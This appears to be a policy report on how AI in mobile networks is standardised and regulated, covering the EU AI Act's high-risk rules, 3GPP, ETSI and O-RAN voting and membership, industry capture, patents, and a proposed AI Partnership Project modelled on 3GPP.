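A vendor may not know whether its customer is a critical entity, because operators can keep that status confidential. The European Commission suggests that the operator can require compliance with the AI Act in its purchase documents without disclosing why. A careful operator could set the same requirement for a model that the Act does not classify as high-risk.

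An AI model inside a product such as a phone can also be classed as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party safety assessment under certain EU product laws, including the Radio Equipment Directive. However, the Digital Omnibus excludes products that need third-party assessment only because of risks that do not affect health and safety, such as radio interference. A beam-prediction model in an ordinary phone should therefore stay outside the high-risk class.

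### Who writes the European standards

The AI Act states its duties in general terms, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it has met the duties the standard covers. This presumption of conformity applies only once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal. Companies can comply in other ways, but then they have to show that they meet the duties.

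The Commission asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, to write these standards. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they do the work in a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. The Commission did not ask ETSI, the recognised European standards organisation with the closest links to telecoms.

| Date | Event |
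|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards from CEN and CENELEC |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286; the Digital Omnibus postpones the high-risk rules |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation of EN 18286 takes effect |
| April 2027 | Several other standards are due, on earlier forecasts |
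| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for critical infrastructure and other listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products |

Official sources disagree about the extended deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, gives August 2025, while a working paper from the Council of the EU gives August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates for most of the standards, which were still in development in October 2026. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several were not expected before April 2027 and that the Commission was drafting interim guidance in case they were late again.

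The rules for critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them by sixteen months, partly because the standards were not ready. The standards committee's slow progress therefore influenced when the rules would apply, although its members cannot amend the law.

The postponement may also help vendors that act early. If a vendor puts at least one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the rules begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The explanation in the Digital Omnibus does not mention retraining, so a vendor could argue that new weights leave the design unchanged, even if they change the system's behaviour.

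EN 18286 is so far the only standard that gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The presumption took effect after the Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for developing and checking its AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) states that the standard is not specific to any sector. A vendor could therefore follow it without using any of 3GPP's records or messages.

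No 3GPP or O-RAN document gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ETSI republishes TS 28.105 and the R1 documents as technical specifications, not harmonised standards, so its versions do not give one either. Nor does EN 304 223, ETSI's own European Standard on AI security. A vendor could still use the records described in TS 28.105 as evidence, for example of how it tested a model, but it would have to persuade the authorities that the evidence was sufficient.

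Two EU laws could give ETSI more influence and bring telecom expertise into the legal standards. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to ask the European standards organisations for further standards that combine the AI Act with product laws, and ETSI already writes standards for radio equipment. ETSI is also helping to write standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's conditions will also count as meeting the AI Act's security requirements. Even so, 3GPP's recommendations on monitoring or fairness would become duties only if somebody wrote them into a harmonised standard and the Commission cited it.

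### Features that nobody may switch on

A specification also has no effect if nobody uses it. An optional feature comes into use only if a vendor builds it, an operator buys it, and the operator's engineers switch it on. Features that link a phone to a base station need support on both sides. Suppose 40% of phones and 50% of base stations support beam prediction, and operators have switched it on in 60% of the base stations that support it. If these shares are independent, only 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12% of connections can use the feature.

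Companies may also wait for one another to act. A chip maker has little reason to add a feature that no network uses, and a network vendor has little reason to support one that no phone offers. Because of this coordination problem, a common format may go unused even when everyone would benefit from it.

The NWDAF is the best test of adoption because it dates from Release 15. To use it, an operator needs "standalone" 5G, which has its own core rather than a 4G one. Computer Weekly's *5G standalone adoption accelerates mobile core network market* cites a 2025 estimate by the research firm Dell'Oro that 70 operators had deployed standalone 5G, in 39 countries and territories. If the estimate is right, at most 70 operators could have been using an NWDAF at the time, and probably fewer were, because the function is optional.

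AMD's *5G Core Operator Survey* suggests wider use of standalone 5G, with 35% of operator respondents reporting nationwide service. That is a share of the people who answered, not of all operators, and it doesn't show how many had an NWDAF.

There is less evidence on the NWDAF itself. In February, GSMA (2026) published a white paper on Huawei's core network that describes the function as in commercial use in "multiple countries around the world". Huawei sells core networks, so it has an interest in presenting the function as established. The statement is credible evidence that some operators use the function, but it does not show how many do or whether they act on its predictions.

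Researchers have had little operational data. *Towards Network Data Analytics in 5G Systems and Beyond* (2025) reviewed more than 70 articles and found that most covered a limited set of methods and uses because few datasets were available. It also proposed two new uses to encourage adoption, which suggests that operators did not yet consider the analytics function indispensable.

There appears to be no public count of operators that use the training requests or reports in TS 28.105. China Mobile's large trial does not show whether its vendors' products exchange the standardized records. Vendors can manage their own models through private interfaces, and an operator with a single vendor may see little reason to pay for anything else.

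Surveys could fill this gap. Analysys Mason's *Open Network Index* (2026), produced with Dell, already surveys 50 large operators about open networks. A similar survey could ask which AI management features operators have bought, which they have switched on, and whether they have ever used one to withdraw a model.

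## Judging whether industry has captured the process

Companies that make, sell or buy AI models for mobile networks also write nearly all the rules for them. This amounts to industry capture only if the rules also serve those companies at other people's expense. Largely the same companies wrote the rules that let a phone work abroad, and subscribers benefit from those rules.

### Why business tends to win on quiet issues

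The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that companies often get their way on technical matters because the public cares little about them. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made their rules on corporate control, which determine who can take over a company. Managers largely got to make those rules because they lobbied skilfully and legislators deferred to them. Campaign donations mattered much less. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes the book's summary: "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Salience means how much the public cares about an issue. The book's example of a high-salience issue is executive pay, which angers many voters.

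3GPP publishes its meeting documents, so anyone can download the proposals for fairness metrics that its management group, SA5, left out of TS 28.105. But very few people outside the industry know that SA5 exists, so the issue can get little public attention.

Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that handing an issue to a committee of experts favours business, because companies appoint or employy many of the experts. On a quiet issue, nobody is likely to challenge this bias except where companies disagree. The description fits a 3GPP working group well, although Culpepper was not writing about telecom standards. If it is right, companies should go unchecked except where their interests differ and they check one another, as they have over training data from phones.

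A reader can check a standards body for capture by asking who may join and what membership costs, who votes, who drafts the standards, who chairs the meetings, who owns the patents, and who is absent.

### Joining 3GPP and keeping a vote

Any member of one of 3GPP's seven regional partners can register as an "individual member" if it commits to contributing to the work and to using the results as far as feasible. A university or a consumer organisation could qualify. UKTIN's *Standards for Telecoms*, written by a group of British standards experts, counted 2,343 individual members in 2024. Fewer than half of the 56 British members had their headquarters in the UK. The group found one university and no more than eight small firms among the 56. The large British members were mainly operators.

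Attending meetings is the main burden of taking part. Under the working procedures that 3GPP (2026) put into force in January, a member normally gains a vote in a working group at the second face-to-face meeting it attends, and loses it after missing three in a row. At a face-to-face meeting, only people in the room may vote or raise a formal objection.

Suppose a consumer organisation wants to follow one working group that holds six week-long, in-person meetings a year, and each trip costs €3,000. Attending every meeting would cost €18,000 a year in travel and take six weeks of an expert's time, plus many more weeks of reading. The organisation could keep its vote by attending every third meeting, for €6,000. But the group could then agree a proposal and build on it before the delegate returned.

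A cheaper way to take part is as a Market Representation Partner, which can advise but not vote. 3GPP's partners can invite an organisation to take this role if it speaks for a whole sector. In November 2025 they unanimously admitted IALA, the international body for lighthouses and other marine navigation aids, according to 3GPP (2025). Users from outside the industry can therefore be heard if they are organised and know what they want from the specifications. Mobile subscribers are much harder to organise than lighthouse authorities, especially around a detail such as a field in a training report.

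### How a minority can block a proposal

3GPP's groups try to reach consensus, which the procedures define as the absence of sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. If they fail, the chair can call a vote. A proposal needs 71% of the votes cast to pass, not counting abstentions, so if 100 members vote for or against, 30 opponents can block it.

A large company may hold many memberships, because its subsidiaries can join separately and through different regional partners. 3GPP therefore caps each corporate group at 16 votes per ballot, with no more than eight through any one partner. The voting software that enforces these caps dates from February 2024, according to 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes*. The table shows how much blocking power corporate groups still have under the caps.

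| Corporate groups voting no, each at the cap | Votes against | Largest ballot they can block without allies |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16 | 55 votes |
| Two | 32 | 110 votes |
| Three | 48 | 165 votes |

A vote during a meeting also needs a quorum of 30% of the members entitled to vote. In a group with 180 such members, 54 votes would meet the quorum, and a single company with 16 of those votes could defeat the proposal. Few companies are likely to have 16 eligible memberships in one working group, but two or three large vendors acting together could block many proposals.

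The threshold favours whoever is content with the existing text. In the AI specifications, a missing rule usually leaves the matter to the vendor. Operators who wanted a mandatory validation score would need 71% of the votes to pass it, while vendors who opposed it could block it with 30%. Delegates can estimate the result and drop a proposal that would fail, so the threshold has an effect even when no vote is held. Operators have the same power to block a rule that would hurt them.

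The chair also has some influence over the result. If a group has to choose between options A and B, the chair puts them to the vote one at a time and decides the order. Suppose 40 members prefer A, 35 prefer B and 25 reject both. If the members who prefer A or B are willing to vote for either, whichever option comes first wins with 75%.

A chair can also declare a "working agreement" when a clear majority faces sustained opposition from a small minority. The agreement stands unless a member challenges it at least seven days before the meeting that would vote on it. An organisation with one part-time delegate is probably more likely than a well-staffed company to notice the agreement too late to challenge it.

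A new 3GPP project needs the support of at least four individual members. The procedures use corporate groups only to calculate voting rights, so as worded, four subsidiaries of one company could meet this requirement. One of 3GPP's three main groups would still have to approve the project.

### Who drafts the text

ABI Research's *Top Three 5G 3GPP Contributors* (2024) counted the documents that companies submitted to 3GPP from 2016 to June 2024. The last column is calculated from the other two.

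| Company | Contributions | Share approved | Approved, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 95,411 | 39% | 37,200 |
| Ericsson | 78,046 | 37% | 28,900 |
| Nokia | 54,892 | 37% | 20,300 |

Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia all make network equipment. Their approval rates are almost the same, which is some evidence that the working groups do not favour one of them. Huawei leads almost entirely because it submits more contributions. An earlier study by the research firm Strategy Analytics also put these three companies in front, but found that Nokia had the best approval rate, according to EU Reporter's *Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia lead in 5G contributions* (2020).

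The number of documents a company submits is a rough guide to its influence, because a corrected cross-reference counts as much as a new procedure. Counting documents also encourages companies to split one idea into several. It would be better to trace each field in a finished clause, such as the training request in TS 28.105, back to the company that proposed it.

Two academic studies go further than counting. Aija Leiponen's *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008) used several years of data on companies in 3GPP to examine whether their alliances and outside memberships were related to their influence on new specifications. Companies contributed more when they were connected to their peers through industry consortia outside 3GPP. The data cannot fully separate cause from effect, since a company that decides to invest in standards may both join more consortia and write more proposals. But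 the finding suggests that some of the bargaining takes place before the formal meeting, where a newcomer would not see it. Companies working on AI standards have many opportunities for such bargaining. For example, three operators co-authored Nokia's explainability proposals, and two of them had helped found the O-RAN ALLIANCE.

For *Unpacking 3GPP Standards* (2018), Justus Baron and Kirti Gupta built a database from 3GPP's own records, including attendance, contributions and requests to change specifications. Gupta worked for Qualcomm, which earns much of its profit from patents on these standards. The study is useful here mainly because it shows that outsiders can reconstruct who proposed what, and they could do the same for the AI specifications.

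### Who chairs the groups

Chairs and vice-chairs must act impartially, but UKTIN points out that their posts give them direct access to discussions about schedules and priorities. Decisions about what to work on and when can matter as much as votes. SA5, for example, left out fairness metrics partly because it had far more use cases than it could fit into one release.

In October 2021, Chinese organisations held 20 of these posts, American ones 12 and South Korean ones seven, according to SESEC, a project that represents European standards interests in China. The Chinese share was 36%, up from 17% in 2012 and 19% in 2017. Posts were spread more evenly among companies. Samsung held seven, Huawei six, and China Mobile, Ericsson and Qualcomm four each. If 20 posts were 36% of the total, there were about 55, so no company held more than about 13%.

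*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* describes testimony by American officials that Huawei's growing number of posts across standards bodies could lead to standards that put US companies at a disadvantage. But ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank that also wants to protect American technological leadership, found that conflict in 3GPP was rare, that representation did not seem dramatically skewed, and that the governance rules were generally working well.

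Most of the posts came up for election again in 2025. TelecomTV's *Running towards Rel-19 freeze* reports that SA5 elected a chair from Huawei and vice-chairs from Ericsson and China Unicom. 3GPP lists a chair from Nokia and vice-chairs from Huawei and Samsung for RAN3, one of the radio groups.

3GPP tightened its rules on balanced leadership the same year. No more than two of a working group's three leaders may come from companies with the same "designation", which roughly means the same home region. A group may have two leaders with the same designation for at most four years in a row, unless nobody else stands. SA5 has two leaders from Chinese companies, so it appears to be at the limit.

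The vote caps and the balance rules both address dominance by one company or region. Politicians and newspapers have followed that part of 3GPP's governance, so the reforms fit Culpepper's argument. Neither reform gives subscribers a greater say, an issue that has attracted much less attention.

### Weighted votes in ETSI

ETSI has a broader membership than 3GPP. UKTIN counted 111 British members in 2024, including 38 manufacturers, nine network operators, eight universities and three non-profit user associations. But a company's fee and number of votes both rise with its telecoms turnover, so a large vendor could outvote several small firms combined.

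In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the European Commission objected that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than bodies representing whole groups of stakeholders. Later that year the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, which has applied since July 2023. When the Commission requests a standard, only representatives of national standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France, may now take three kinds of decision:

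- whether to accept the Commission's request
- whether to accept the new projects needed to fulfil it
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard

The heads of national delegations also adopt ETSI's statutes and rules of procedure (ETSI, 2023).

The reform has little effect on the AI rules for mobile networks. The Commission did not request TS 28.105 or O-RAN's R1 documents, so the three restrictions do not apply to them. Even for a requested standard, company engineers can still write the draft. National bodies also have company members, and a multinational with offices in ten countries may be able to join ten of them. The regulation limits a large company's voting power at the end of the process more than its influence at the beginning.

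### The operators who founded O-RAN

Operators, who are the vendors' customers, formally control the O-RAN ALLIANCE. Only operators can be full members. Vendors, research institutes and others take part as contributors, who can write specifications but cannot sit on the board. The five founding operators have permanent board seats, and the other operators elect the rest of the board from among themselves.

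An operator-led body should be less likely to let vendors withhold information, and O-RAN's rules partly fit this expectation. For example, R1 requires support for performance reports, while TS 28.105 makes the validation score optional. But R1 lets whoever registers a model choose the figures, so the operators did not use their position to demand independent evidence. Operator control also does little for subscribers when their interests differ from the operators', as they can over energy saving.

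A dispute in 2021 showed the limits of the founders' power. That August, Nokia paused its technical work in O-RAN because some of the Chinese participants were on US government blacklists. American export rules restrict what companies may share with organisations on one of those blacklists, the Entity List, and Nokia feared that exchanging technical documents in a working group could break the rules. The United States had created an exemption in 2020 for standards work involving Huawei, but it did not cover other listed companies. In September O-RAN's board changed its participation documents and procedures, and Nokia returned. The US government extended the exemption to other listed companies a year later.

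Nokia had no seat on the board, but it could pressure the founders because O-RAN needed its engineers and products. The dispute is therefore better evidence of mutual dependence than of capture by either side. It also showed that American law could affect who was able to work together in a body whose founders included a Chinese state-owned operator.

O-RAN is harder to examine than 3GPP. It publishes its finished specifications but restricts its working papers to participants, so outsiders can't calculate approval rates or trace a clause to its author. UKTIN found less complete data on O-RAN's membership than on 3GPP's or ETSI's, although it identified five British universities among the contributors.

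### Patents on managing and explaining models

A patent is "standard-essential" if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention. The owner can collect royalties from every company that makes a compliant product. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) lists three ways in which owners can abuse this position. In a patent ambush, a company hides its patent until the standard is fixed. In a hold-up, it raises its price once others have no alternative. In royalty stacking, many owners each ask for a modest share of a product's price, and ten royalties of 1% add up to 10%.

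3GPP's members must follow the patent policies of the regional partners through which they joined. Under the working procedures, members "should" declare relevant patents as early as possible, and partners should encourage them to offer licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

Some companies have sought patents on the procedures for managing models as well as on radio techniques. Intel's *ML model management in O-RAN* describes a service on the A1 interface, which connects O-RAN's two controllers. The faster controller registers a model with the slower one and reports its accuracy and response time. The slower controller can then order an update, stop the model, or replace it with an earlier version that performed acceptably. O-RAN had already listed model management among A1's services, and Intel's text adds a detailed design. Because O-RAN keeps its working papers private,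 the public cannot check whether Intel also proposed this design to the alliance.

The second example, on trust, is also a patent. The European Patent Office's *Trust Related Management of Artificial Intelligence or Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) describes an invention in which two parts of a network exchange messages about a model's explainability. The first filing dates from July 2021, and the office granted the patent in June 2024. The patent names fairness, explainability and robustness as factors in trust. Nokia proposed the same three to SA5 in August 2022, thirteen months after the first filing. The match suggests a possible connection but does not prove one, since the three terms are common in writing about trustworthy AI. To establish a connection, an investigator would have to check whether the patent's owner or inventors also wrote the 3GPP proposals, and whether the claimed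 messages match the proposed ones.

Even if there is a connection, the patent's owner seems to have gained little from the standard so far. TS 28.105 has an optional text field for explanations but no message exchange between two trust managers. The patent would probably have been worth more if SA5 had adopted fuller trust procedures.

Patents give companies a reason to add features to a specification, including some that protect the public. They could also lead rivals to oppose a useful feature because another company would collect the royalties. Nothing in the public record suggests that rivals opposed the fairness metrics for this reason.

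### Who is missing from the room

The committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act offers a comparison from outside telecoms. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of its participants, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who said they belonged to it. The group's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 of them.

| Who they represented | People | Share |
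|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The count is incomplete, and people who advertise their standards work may differ from those who don't. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reaches a majority of 55% by adding corporations and consultancies together, although some consultants may have had other clients. In its reply, the European Commission accepted that industry was in the majority, described this as a functional feature of technical standards, and said that civil society was better represented than in standards for other safety laws.

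Civil society seems to make up a smaller share of 3GPP and ETSI than it did of a committee that campaigners regard as dominated by industry. UKTIN mentions no civil society group in its account of 3GPP's British members, and the three user associations in ETSI make up less than 3% of its British membership. These figures cover only one country and may miss some organisations.

Delegate numbers can also make support for a position look broader than it is. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory about delegates from seven countries who supported the same view and turned out to have the same line manager. 3GPP's caps limit this tactic in a formal vote, but not in the discussions beforehand, where seven similar speeches can still make a position look popular.

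A case at the UN's International Telecommunication Union shows what absent groups might have contributed. In 2020 China Telecom proposed a facial recognition standard there. *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* (2023) recounts how the European Commission objected that the draft had no safeguards for personal data. The United States, Canada and others also raised concerns, and together they blocked the proposal, although a China Telecom employee chaired the meeting. The privacy objection came from public authorities, and a rival camera maker would have had little reason to raise it.

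### Can rivalry and good design prevent capture?

Defenders of industry-led standards point out that companies are not a single bloc. Mueller and Yoo argue that firms at different levels of the AI industry have competing priorities, which makes it harder for one group to dominate. There is plenty of evidence for this in the telecom bodies. Operators and chip makers disagree about who should control phone data, and companies' positions on a reference model for CSI compression mostly reflected their own costs. But Mueller and Yoo accept that such rivalry does not guarantee that other groups will be heard. For example, a vendor and an operator may disagree about the rest of an energy-saving contract but agree not to measure its effect on users at the edge of a cell.

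Publication is a second safeguard, and it is a real one in 3GPP's case because researchers can count contributions and journalists can find out which companies opposed a requirement. But it works only if somebody checks the records. Mueller and Yoo expect companies that choose weak standards over stricter ones to face a public backlash, which would give them a reason to cooperate with civil society. Culpepper's argument is the main difficulty for this view, because a backlash requires public attention. A missing field in a network management specification would almost certainly not make the news, even if a biased recruitment system might.

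The scarcity of expertise is a stronger argument. Only a few thousand people could usefully discuss how often a phone should measure its beams, and most of them work for the industry. Mueller and Yoo note that salaries for new AI PhDs have reached $800,000, which few regulators could match. Specifications would be worse without company engineers. However, their expertise does not cover every decision they make. An engineer can calculate how much energy a model saves and how many people get slower service as a result, but has no special authority to decide whether the tradeoff is acceptable.

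Industry can also capture regulators. Mueller and Yoo cite a study of the US Environmental Protection Agency in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups. Moving the work from 3GPP to a government office would therefore not remove the problem, and the office would probably depend on the same companies for information.

Mueller and Yoo conclude that careful design can control capture. They suggest financial support for under-represented groups, more transparency, rules on conflicts of interest, and consensus within each type of participant instead of among all participants together. The last idea would change 3GPP the most. Suppose a working group has 60 vendors, 30 operators and ten public interest organisations, and all ten oppose a proposal that the other 90 support. The proposal would pass under the present threshold with 90%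 support, but would fail if each group had to agree separately.

This would give ten organisations a veto over 90 companies, which could delay urgent technical work. It would also give companies a reason to set up friendly organisations in the smallest group. 3GPP could reduce both risks by applying the rule only to requirements that affect the public, such as fairness or emergency calls, and by making organisations disclose their funding. ICANN, which manages internet names and addresses, already divides its participants by type. Mueller and Yoo report continuing complaints about the influence of companies that sell domain names, but regard ICANN's survival as evidence that private governance can work among competing interests.

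In the telecom bodies, public interest groups would need funding before a separate vote, because the vote is worthless if none of them can afford to attend.

### One company's capture and a shared blind spot

The evidence is fairly strong that no single company has captured 3GPP's AI work. The largest contributors have similar approval rates, several companies share the leadership posts, and the caps limit how much a company can use its subsidiaries in a vote. A few large vendors still have much more influence than anyone else, partly because they do much more of the work.

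A shared oversight is more plausible than a conspiracy. Companies that compete fiercely can still overlook the same problem because it harms none of them, and that would be enough to explain why the specifications protect operators and vendors better than subscribers.

There is some evidence against the harsher view that companies deliberately kept such rules out. Nokia, a vendor, proposed the fairness metrics, and SA5 had a technical reason for leaving them out, since it had not agreed on how to define them.

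If a regulator asked companies to define a measure, their response would help to show whether they had overlooked the problem or deliberately captured the process. Companies that had overlooked it should be willing to define one, while those that had wanted to avoid it would be more likely to resist or to write a definition that every product could meet.

3GPP's procedures make this test possible. When a country or region has its own regulatory requirement, 3GPP must include it in the specifications as an option, and its technical groups are not supposed to debate whether to do so. A regulator could therefore require operators to report how many users at the edge of a cell fall below a minimum speed while a model is saving energy, and under the rules a minority of members could not block the option. Company engineers would still draft the details, so the regulator itself would need to define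 the minimum speed and what counts as the edge of a cell.

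## Deciding whether the telecom method can govern AI elsewhere

Three of 3GPP's seven partners are considering whether its way of working would suit AI outside telecoms. ETSI, South Korea's TTA and Japan's TTC signed a letter of intent in Seoul to study an "AI Partnership Project" modelled on 3GPP, TeleSemana (2026) reported on 2 November. Companies would lead the project, which would coordinate standards for secure, interoperable, human-centred AI.

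The letter doesn't create an organisation or start any technical work. The three bodies have not set a date for deciding whether to go ahead, or agreed on how the project would be governed or which technologies and test methods it would cover. Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers* describes the next step only as "preliminary activities".

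Some of what the project might offer already exists. ETSI and TTA have cooperated since 1992, and their current agreement, renewed in March 2025, lets each adopt the other's documents, according to ETSI (2025). 3GPP goes further because its partners' members write a single text together. But two of its partners, ATIS in North America and CCSA in China, did not sign the letter, although most developers of the strongest general-purpose models are American or Chinese. Those developers could still take part by joining ETSI. Bettina Funk, who chairs ETSI's general assembly, acknowledged that regions sometimes have different priorities for AI standards, TeleSemana reports.

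The project would also have competitors. In December 2025 ISO, IEC and ITU, the three main international standards bodies, issued a Seoul Statement on AI at a summit with over 300 participants from 65 countries, according to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025). They committed to, among other things, making the community of standards writers more inclusive and doing more public-private work on training and skills, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). In June 2026 the standards authorities of South Korea, Singapore, the UK, Australia and Canada signed a pact to gain more influence over international AI rules, according to The Korea Times' *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* (2026). AI companies can choose which of these efforts to send engineers to,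 if any.

ITU signed another letter of intent in November 2026, with the operators' association GSMA. The letter covers the use of AI in telecoms rather than the application of telecom methods to AI. *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI* (de Looper, 2026) reports that it is non-binding and has no funding or timeline yet.

### The case for standards over regulation

Mueller and Yoo make the general case for bodies of this kind. They argue that private standards work better than government regulation when both are judged by how they perform in practice, not that private standards are ideal. They compare the two on architecture, expertise, agility and scale.

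Architecture here means who makes the choices. A regulator's rule binds everyone even if it is mistaken, while companies can choose not to use a bad standard. For example, many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Standards bodies also compete with each other. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers founded a separate body for the web because they were tired of slow progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force.

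This argument fits 3GPP badly. Earlier generations of mobile networks had rival standards, and 3GPP's major achievement was helping to replace them with a single one. A project that copied 3GPP would offer coordination more than competition.

Voluntary standards also have a weakness. Mueller and Yoo accept that a company may ignore a standard on bias that costs money and brings in no sales. They answer that government should act as a backstop. It can threaten to regulate if the standards are too weak, and punish companies that falsely claim to follow them. Courts can also treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. These are good answers, but they support standards backed by law, as in telecoms, rather than purely voluntary ones.

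Mueller and Yoo argue that the people who build AI see its failures first and are more willing to follow rules they helped to write. Their involvement also exposes standards to industry capture.

The argument about agility is that laws go out of date quickly. The EU spent over a year drafting its AI Act assuming that each system would have one purpose, then had to rework the draft after ChatGPT appeared. California's bill SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers that used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Within months of the governor's veto, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computing.

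Standards bodies can be slow as well. 3GPP froze its first air-interface specifications for AI eighteen months after it froze the release containing the study behind them. In Europe, late standards helped delay the law itself. Moving faster is also risky. Mueller and Yoo describe how ISO planned a complete architecture for computer networks in the 1980s, before engineers knew what would work. That architecture lost to simpler internet protocols that their designers had already tested. The evidence on agility therefore supports standards less clearly than Mueller and Yoo suggest.

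International reach is the strongest part of Mueller and Yoo's case for using standards to govern telecoms, but one of the weakest parts of their case for AI. A standard can cross borders without a treaty, and phones have to work abroad. But Mueller and Yoo concede that AI depends much less on global uniformity than the internet does, because a developer can adapt a system to one country's rules without breaking it elsewhere. A common standard would still save developers the cost of building several versions.

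### What the people who write and use standards report

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi tested some of these hopes in 50 interviews with AI standards experts. They chose people with different interests, including standards writers, members of rival industry groups, and potential users in companies and government. To keep the subject manageable, they focused on standards for reducing bias in large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

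The interviewees respected ISO, IEC and ITU for their procedures and broad membership, but described four problems: weak incentives to adopt the standards, unequal participation, disagreements about values, and the speed and complexity of the technology. Some companies have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, but the interviewees regarded it as an exception, partly because companies can find similar guidance elsewhere. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, publishes technical reports, and the consortium MLCommons publishes benchmarks. The competition that Mueller and Yoo welcome can therefore leave each standard with few users.

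The interviews cannot show how low adoption is. Roberts and Ziosi note that no public dataset records who uses which standard, and that standards writers have an interest in promoting their own institutions. Bias is also especially hard to standardize because discrimination laws differ between countries and people disagree about what is fair. Standards for a less disputed subject, such as reporting security flaws, might do better. But 3GPP's management group had much the same difficulty with its fairness metrics, so the problem is not limited to ISO or language models.

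Roberts and Ziosi advise the established bodies to work on "trailing-edge" issues, which experts already understand fairly well, and to partner with newer organisations that can handle "leading-edge" technical detail. For instance, a formal standard might require developers to test for bias and publish the results, while a body such as MLCommons maintained the tests and replaced them as models changed.

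This is sensible advice, and following it would require the AI Partnership Project to depart from the approach of 3GPP, the body it is modeled on. 3GPP writes detailed specifications, in one case down to the number of layers in a neural network. A general AI project that worked the same way would take on the work that Roberts and Ziosi think established standards bodies are least suited to.

A second difficulty comes from ETSI's own view of standards. In slides from April, ETSI (2026) recommends that standards define a "minimum interoperability profile" and leave companies free to differ in performance and features. That works well for connecting products, but most of the public's worries about general-purpose models are about how the models behave, which this approach would largely leave to the companies.

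### The conditions behind 3GPP's success

Five conditions helped 3GPP's specifications get adopted. The table compares them with the conditions for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software and sometimes other agents.

| Condition | Mobile networks | General-purpose models | Agents that communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products must connect | Yes | Rarely, since a model can work alone | Yes |
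| A few large buyers | Yes, the operators | No, customers are in every sector | Partly, where large platforms control access |
| Licensed spectrum | Yes | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Shared patents | Yes | Little, since developers rely mostly on secrecy | Little, since important protocols are open source |
| Common tests | Yes | Partly, for a limited range of tasks | For message formats, but much less for behaviour |

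Even within telecoms, the main reason to standardise AI is that companies need their products to work together. Vendors and operators had used AI for some time as "an implementation choice", as 3GPP puts it, without a common standard for the models. 3GPP began to specify AI procedures in detail when different companies' products had to carry them out together. Roberts and Ziosi find comparatively little demand for such standards among developers of advanced AI, apart from open-source projects. A company that uses one developer's chatbot does not usually need it to work with another's.

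Large buyers can partly make up for this. An operator that buys a fifth of a vendor's base stations can insist on seeing validation scores, but a hospital that accounts for one ten-thousandth of an AI developer's sales probably cannot. Governments could buy as a group. Cloud companies that resell many developers' models could set conditions for all those developers, but they may have little reason to if strict conditions would drive customers to a competitor.

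An operator needs a spectrum licence to transmit, so the regulator knows which company is responsible and can withdraw its licence. A government could create a similar licence for AI, but its force would come from the law, not from a standards body.

Companies pay engineers to work on 3GPP standards partly because they hope to earn patent royalties. An AI developer that contributed its best testing methods might only help its rivals. But a standard with few patents is cheaper to adopt.

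General-purpose models are harder to test than models that predict a phone's strongest beam. A laboratory can check the phone's prediction by measuring which beam was strongest, but many questions put to a general-purpose model have no single right answer. A developer can also train a model on a published test, which raises its score without making it equally good at other tasks.

The telecom method suits agents better, because agents have to exchange messages with other companies' software. An agent that books a flight deals with an airline's software and perhaps a bank's, so all three need common formats. One such format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to outside tools and data. But OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic already take part in a body that does this work, the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. South Korea's telecom research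 institute ETRI joined it in August to help standardise MCP (박, 2026, *韓, 에이전틱 AI 글로벌 표준 경쟁 합류…ETRI, AAIF 가입*). The AI Partnership Project would need to offer these companies something the foundation does not.

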